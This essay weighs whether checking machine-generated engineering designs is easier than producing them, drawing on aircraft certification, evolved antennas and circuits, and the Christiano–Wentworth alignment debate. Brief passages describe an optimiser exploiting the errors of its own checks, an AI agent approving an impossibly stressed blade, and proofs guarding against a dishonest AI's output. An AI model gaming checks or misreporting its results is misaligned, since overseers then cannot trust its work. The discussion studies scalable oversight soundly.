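This problem affects rules less when they state what a product must withstand and don't specify its shape. The FAA says the basic intent of its rule on proof of structure hasn't changed since the early 1940s. The rule has lasted through several generations of materials because it requires a structure to carry its load, however it is built. A test to ultimate load can reveal an unexpected weakness, but it won't reveal corrosion that takes ten years or the effect of a load that nobody thought to apply.

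Authorities can also add requirements when they see something new. When Boeing wanted to certify a composite fuselage, Safarian and his colleagues at the FAA asked what would happen if it hit the ground. Boeing had to show that passengers' backs wouldn't break, that the luggage racks and floor would hold, and that people would have room to get out. It compared simulations with drop tests that used lost luggage. According to Digital Engineering, one test facility was too low to reach the required impact speed of 30 feet per second, but the simulations matched the tests at 22. An impact at 30 feet per second has 86% more energy than one at 22, so the FAA relied on the simulation well beyond the tested conditions.

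That requirement came before any accident. But a composite fuselage was obviously new, so people asked questions about it. They might not ask about an unusual load path inside an ordinary-looking bracket. EASA's *CS 25.601 General* requires manufacturers to establish the suitability of materials by experience or tests, and EASA cautions in its guidance that past experience may not carry over to new and complex parts, including 3D-printed ones. An engineer still has to recognise that a part is new and complex in this sense.

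Checks also continue after approval. Aircraft makers have to report dangerous faults, and EASA can order inspections or repairs on every aircraft of a type. Garcia lists orders that dealt with *flutter*, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing or tail. The causes included a missing pin, worn joints, trapped water and paint thick enough to unbalance a control surface. A designer simulating a perfect aircraft could hardly have found most of these. Car recalls, such as Tesla's in China over its doors, work the same way.

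Recalls depend on somebody noticing a pattern of failures, and they come too late for some people. Suppose 50,000 cars use the same optimised bracket, and one in 10,000 brackets cracks within ten years. Five garages may each replace one cracked bracket without reporting it. The manufacturer would be more likely to find the fault if it removed a sample of brackets after a few winters and checked them for cracks. It could start such checks with the parts that least resemble anything it has made before.

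## Whether checking a design is easier than producing it

An aviation authority can approve a bracket that its own staff couldn't have designed, because they only have to judge the evidence that it is strong enough. Machine-generated designs appeal to carmakers for the same reason. If finding a good design is hard but checking one is easy, people can safely use designs that they couldn't have made and may not understand.

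A hard Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while any user can soon tell whether the site works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Cook applies this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less when its answers are easy to check.

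### Problems with answers that are quick to check

Computer scientists formalize this idea with the class *NP*. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as n² or n³.

Suppose a carmaker has 60 optional parts, each with a known mass and a known drag saving, and the savings add up. It wants a selection that weighs at most 20 kg and saves at least 30 drag counts. A list of the chosen parts is a certificate, and checking it takes about 120 additions. But there are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast for every large problem of this kind. Most computer scientists believe none exists,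 a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly.

The list proves only that one selection meets the targets. It is harder to prove that no other selection saves more, because that claim covers all the other selections.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, relies on the informal version of this claim. He expects AI systems to do much of the research on making AI do what people intend, with people checking the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI, had argued that people couldn't check such work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

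John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the formal version proves very little. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems are like that. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

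One reply to Wentworth is that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Engineers can likewise ask for a bracket with a larger safety margin. But an engineer who rejects every design that is hard to understand will lose the unusual designs that the search was supposed to find.

### An air conditioner with 4.7 stars

Wentworth's best-known example comes from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). The top-rated new air conditioner he found on Amazon averaged 4.7 stars out of 5. It draws air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window through a single hose. Hot air then leaks in from outside to replace the air that left. A second hose avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. The single-hose unit still cools the room, but inefficiently. Wentworth found no mention of the hot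 air in its 104 reviews. He concludes that manufacturers have no reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice.

Christiano replied that the loss was about 25–30%, which many people might accept for a unit that is easier to set up. He also thought that the official US rating already accounted for the leak. Wentworth then found that about 80% of the rating was based on a test with outdoor air only 1.6°C warmer than the room, so the leaking air does little harm in that test. Christiano agreed that the rating was too high for single-hose units, but thought it understated their loss by less than a factor of two.

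Wentworth then tested his own air conditioner by adding a second hose made of cardboard. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, he reports having predicted that the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors would be at least 50% larger with two hoses than with one.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses |
|---|---|---|
| Room cooler than outdoors, low fan | 11.4°C | 12.6°C |
| Room cooler than outdoors, high fan | 10.4°C | 12.3°C |
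| Room cooler than with the unit off, high fan | 1.4°C | 2.8°C |

The increase was only 10% on the low setting and 19% on the high one, so his prediction was wrong. But the room was 7.3°C cooler than outdoors even with the unit off, so the air conditioner didn't cause most of the difference. Measured against that baseline, two hoses cooled the room about twice as much as one. The factor of two is uncertain, because Wentworth chose this comparison after seeing the data and ran the test with the unit off in the evening, when it was cooler outside.

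A commenter who had developed consumer products pointed out that the single-hose unit had made the room comfortable, and that companies must work within limits such as price and box size. Wentworth estimates that a second hose would add at most $20 to a $300–500 unit.

The star ratings were a poor check because buyers could feel the cool air but had no second unit for comparison. Once someone suspected the fault, they could investigate it with just thermometers and a cardboard tube. Wentworth knew exactly which fault he was looking for, but he still measured the wrong thing at first.

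### Requirements on the list and off it

An engineer checks a design against its written constraints by testing whether g₁(x) ≤ 0, then whether g₂(x) ≤ 0, and so on through the list. To check that nothing important is missing, the engineer would have to show that the design meets every requirement the product has, including those that are on no list because nobody has thought of them.

But a fault is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Anyone who suspected a problem with flush door handles could have disconnected the battery and tried to open the door. Christiano's claim is therefore plausible for checking written requirements and specific suspected faults, but much less plausible for checking that no faults remain.

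In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he can't write down a test for the refrigerator that suits him best, because he doesn't know his own long-term preferences well enough. A mathematical proof that one model was the best wouldn't help him either, since he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those preferences. Ford's engineers had a similar difficulty with knowledge that never reached the written requirements. One commenter has the opposite experience with popular products. When he looks into them, he mostly finds clever features he hadn't known about.

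The two sides also differ on how many faults a check has to catch. Wentworth says that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. One reply is that people delegating work to AI need only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. That may be enough for an early version of a car's roofline, where a missed fault wastes an hour in the wind tunnel, but it isn't enough for a suspension bracket that goes into 50,000 cars.

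### An antenna that nobody would have drawn

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006, with a communications antenna that an evolutionary search had designed. It looks like a badly bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues list the original requirements, which were few and measurable:

- Between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in every direction.
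- The antenna could reflect at most about 0.8% of the power at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency.
- It had to weigh less than 165 g and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide.

According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA built two antennas, each designed by a different evolutionary algorithm. While they were in flight-qualification tests, the mission moved to a lower orbit. The antenna now also had to send a signal along its axis, where the symmetry of the four-armed design left a dead spot.

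The team changed the scoring and searched again, this time for an antenna with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had found branching antennas difficult to make accurately. They had a new design in less than a month. Measurements at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, confirmed that it met the requirements. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional ones.

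This example supports the argument that checking a design is easier than producing it. An antenna has one main function, and engineers can measure how well it performs in every direction that matters, so nobody had to explain why the bends worked. But the team discovered the manufacturing problem with the branching antennas only when they tried to build them.

### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

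In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) avoided simulator errors by testing every candidate circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which software can rewire. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. The search tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

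Only 32 cells contributed to the result, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. But when Thompson held one of these unconnected cells at a constant value, the circuit worked much worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved. It made errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to a different part of the same chip. He doubted that it would work on another chip, though he reports no test. He proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

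The circuit passed Thompson's test, which was to distinguish two tones. A buyer would also expect it to work in the cold and on other chips of the same design, but the score didn't measure either.

### Wireless chips that people don't understand

Engineers at Princeton use deep learning to design the metal structures that carry high-frequency signals on wireless chips. Karahan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024) that designers usually start from familiar templates. The AI can instead produce structures that look random. According to Wireless Design Online (2025), it does in hours what used to take weeks. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, says humans "cannot really understand" the resulting designs, but that they "can work better."

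Princeton University (2025) reports that the AI's designs often outperform traditional chips. For example, an amplifier the group described in 2022 kept its maximum output power within a factor of two from 30 to 94 gigahertz. According to Electronics For You, Sengupta warns that the AI produces some flawed designs, so people still have to oversee it.

As with the ST5 antenna, engineers can measure most of what matters. They send a signal into one port of the structure and record what comes out of the others at each frequency. But an engineer who understands why a shape works can also predict how heat or a neighbouring component will affect it. Without that understanding, engineers have to test the structure under those conditions as well.

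### Proving that two circuits agree

For digital circuits, engineers can sometimes replace measurements with a proof. Suppose a designer simplifies a circuit and wants to know whether it still behaves as before. If A(x) is the output of the old circuit for the input x, and B(x) is the output of the new one, an *equivalence checker* asks:

is there any x for which A(x) ≠ B(x)?

If the program finds an input for which the circuits give different outputs, anyone can confirm it immediately. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits always give the same output for the same input.

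For example, a designer might replace "x AND (x OR y)" with "x". If x is 0, the old circuit gives 0. If x is 1, then "x OR y" is 1, so the old circuit gives 1. The two circuits therefore always agree, and a program can prove this without trying each value of y. Larger proofs save work in the same way. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Some circuits, such as large multipliers, are still hard for programs to check by proof.

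AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and automatic tests to score them. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. Google required the new circuit to pass verification, and its chip designers confirmed that it was correct. They could do this without trusting the language model or understanding how it arrived at the change. The practical gain was small because, as DeepMind acknowledges, design software used later in the process independently found the same saving.

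A proof of this kind covers only the circuit's logic. It assumes that the old circuit was right, and it doesn't show that the new one will stay cool. Thompson's circuit is an extreme example. Its unconnected cells have no effect on the output in a logic diagram, so a proof based on the diagram would still hold if a designer deleted them, but the real circuit would fail.

### What a proof about a car would cover

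A proof about a car's strength or drag would have this form:

if the world behaves as model M describes, then g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every condition u in the set U

Whether a proof about a design applies to the real part depends on the proof's assumptions. A proof that the thin steel tube from the earlier buckling example carries 10 kN would hold only for a perfectly straight tube, and a slightly bowed one yields at a lower load.

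Proofs work better for digital circuits than for car aerodynamics because chipmakers design transistors to behave like simple switches. Carmakers can't control how air behaves, so they still need physical tests to establish the range of conditions in which their turbulence models are accurate, and a proof can't extend that range.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more general method in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines three parts:

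- A *world model* describes how the AI's output affects the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

For a car, the world model might include how steel strength and crash speed vary, and the proof might put an upper limit on the chance that a door jams. The assumptions would be written down, so outsiders could challenge them. A sound verifier would accept a bad design from a dishonest or mistaken AI only if the model or the specification contained an error. People would still have to remember to put each important requirement in the specification, such as that the doors open without power.

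Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme under Dalrymple in 2024 to develop the necessary tools. The approach is still at the research stage, and no carmaker is publicly known to have such a proof for a whole vehicle. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considers verification important but doubts that explicitly written software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. This objection is weaker when a network only proposes shapes, because the verifier can check each shape without checking the network.

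### When there are too many designs to check

A quick check may still not be reliable enough to screen a large number of designs. Suppose it passes 90% of good designs and 2% of bad ones. The table compares 1,500 machine-generated shapes, about as many as JLR's engineers evaluate in a day, with 50 shapes by experienced designers. The share of good designs in each group is invented.

| | Machine-made shapes | Designers' shapes |
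|---|---|---|
| Good designs | 15 of 1,500 | 10 of 50 |
| Good designs that pass | 13.5 | 9 |
| Bad designs that pass | 29.7 | 0.8 |
| Share of passing designs that are bad | 69% | 8% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but a smaller share of the machine-made shapes that pass are good, because fewer of them were good to begin with. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each of the 43 that passed would need about seven hours for each day's batch. If the wind tunnel had room for only five, the team would have to reject the other 38 without a physical test.

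Engineers can add more automatic checks, but an optimiser that uses a check as part of its score will also find that check's errors. A team can guard against this by keeping at least one check out of the search, such as a different simulator that it runs only on the final candidates. If the team keeps adjusting the search until its designs pass this check, the check gradually loses its independence.

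### How well people review a machine's work

There is little direct evidence on how well engineers find faults in machine-generated parts, or how often they defer to the software. The closest experiments come from other fields. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simplified flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events. When it missed one, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

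These percentages come from students using a simulator and may not carry over to engineers with a reputation to protect. But in at least one worrying example from engineering, Du and colleagues' compressor agent approved an impossibly stressed blade, and they presented this as a success.

In a better experiment, researchers would give engineers brackets with planted faults, tell half the engineers that a colleague had designed the parts and the other half that an AI had, and count the faults each group found.

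### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could help find faults. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a language model points out is real. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). For naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, human judges preferred the model's criticism to human criticism in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

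As a commenter on Wentworth's post objects, fixing one reported problem after another doesn't show when the last one is gone. Two reviewers can provide a rough estimate. If one finds a faults, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = a·b ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a bracket's specification, the other finds 10, and eight of the faults are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 15 faults in total. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so about one should remain. But if there are another 15 faults that neither reviewer can detect, the formula still gives 15, while the true number is 30.

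Reviewers that share training data are more likely to have the same blind spots. If each misses a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 10%, the chance is 1% for independent reviewers, 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5, and 10% for reviewers that always miss the same faults. In the last case, the second reviewer adds nothing.

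Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

How much a second AI helps with a car therefore depends on the kind of fault. A language model that can supply the strength of common alloys could well have flagged the compressor blade, even if it had been trained on much the same text as the agent. But two surrogates trained on the same simulator tend to share its errors, and a language model that reads only their results cannot detect those errors. The team needs data from outside the simulator to find them, such as wind-tunnel measurements.
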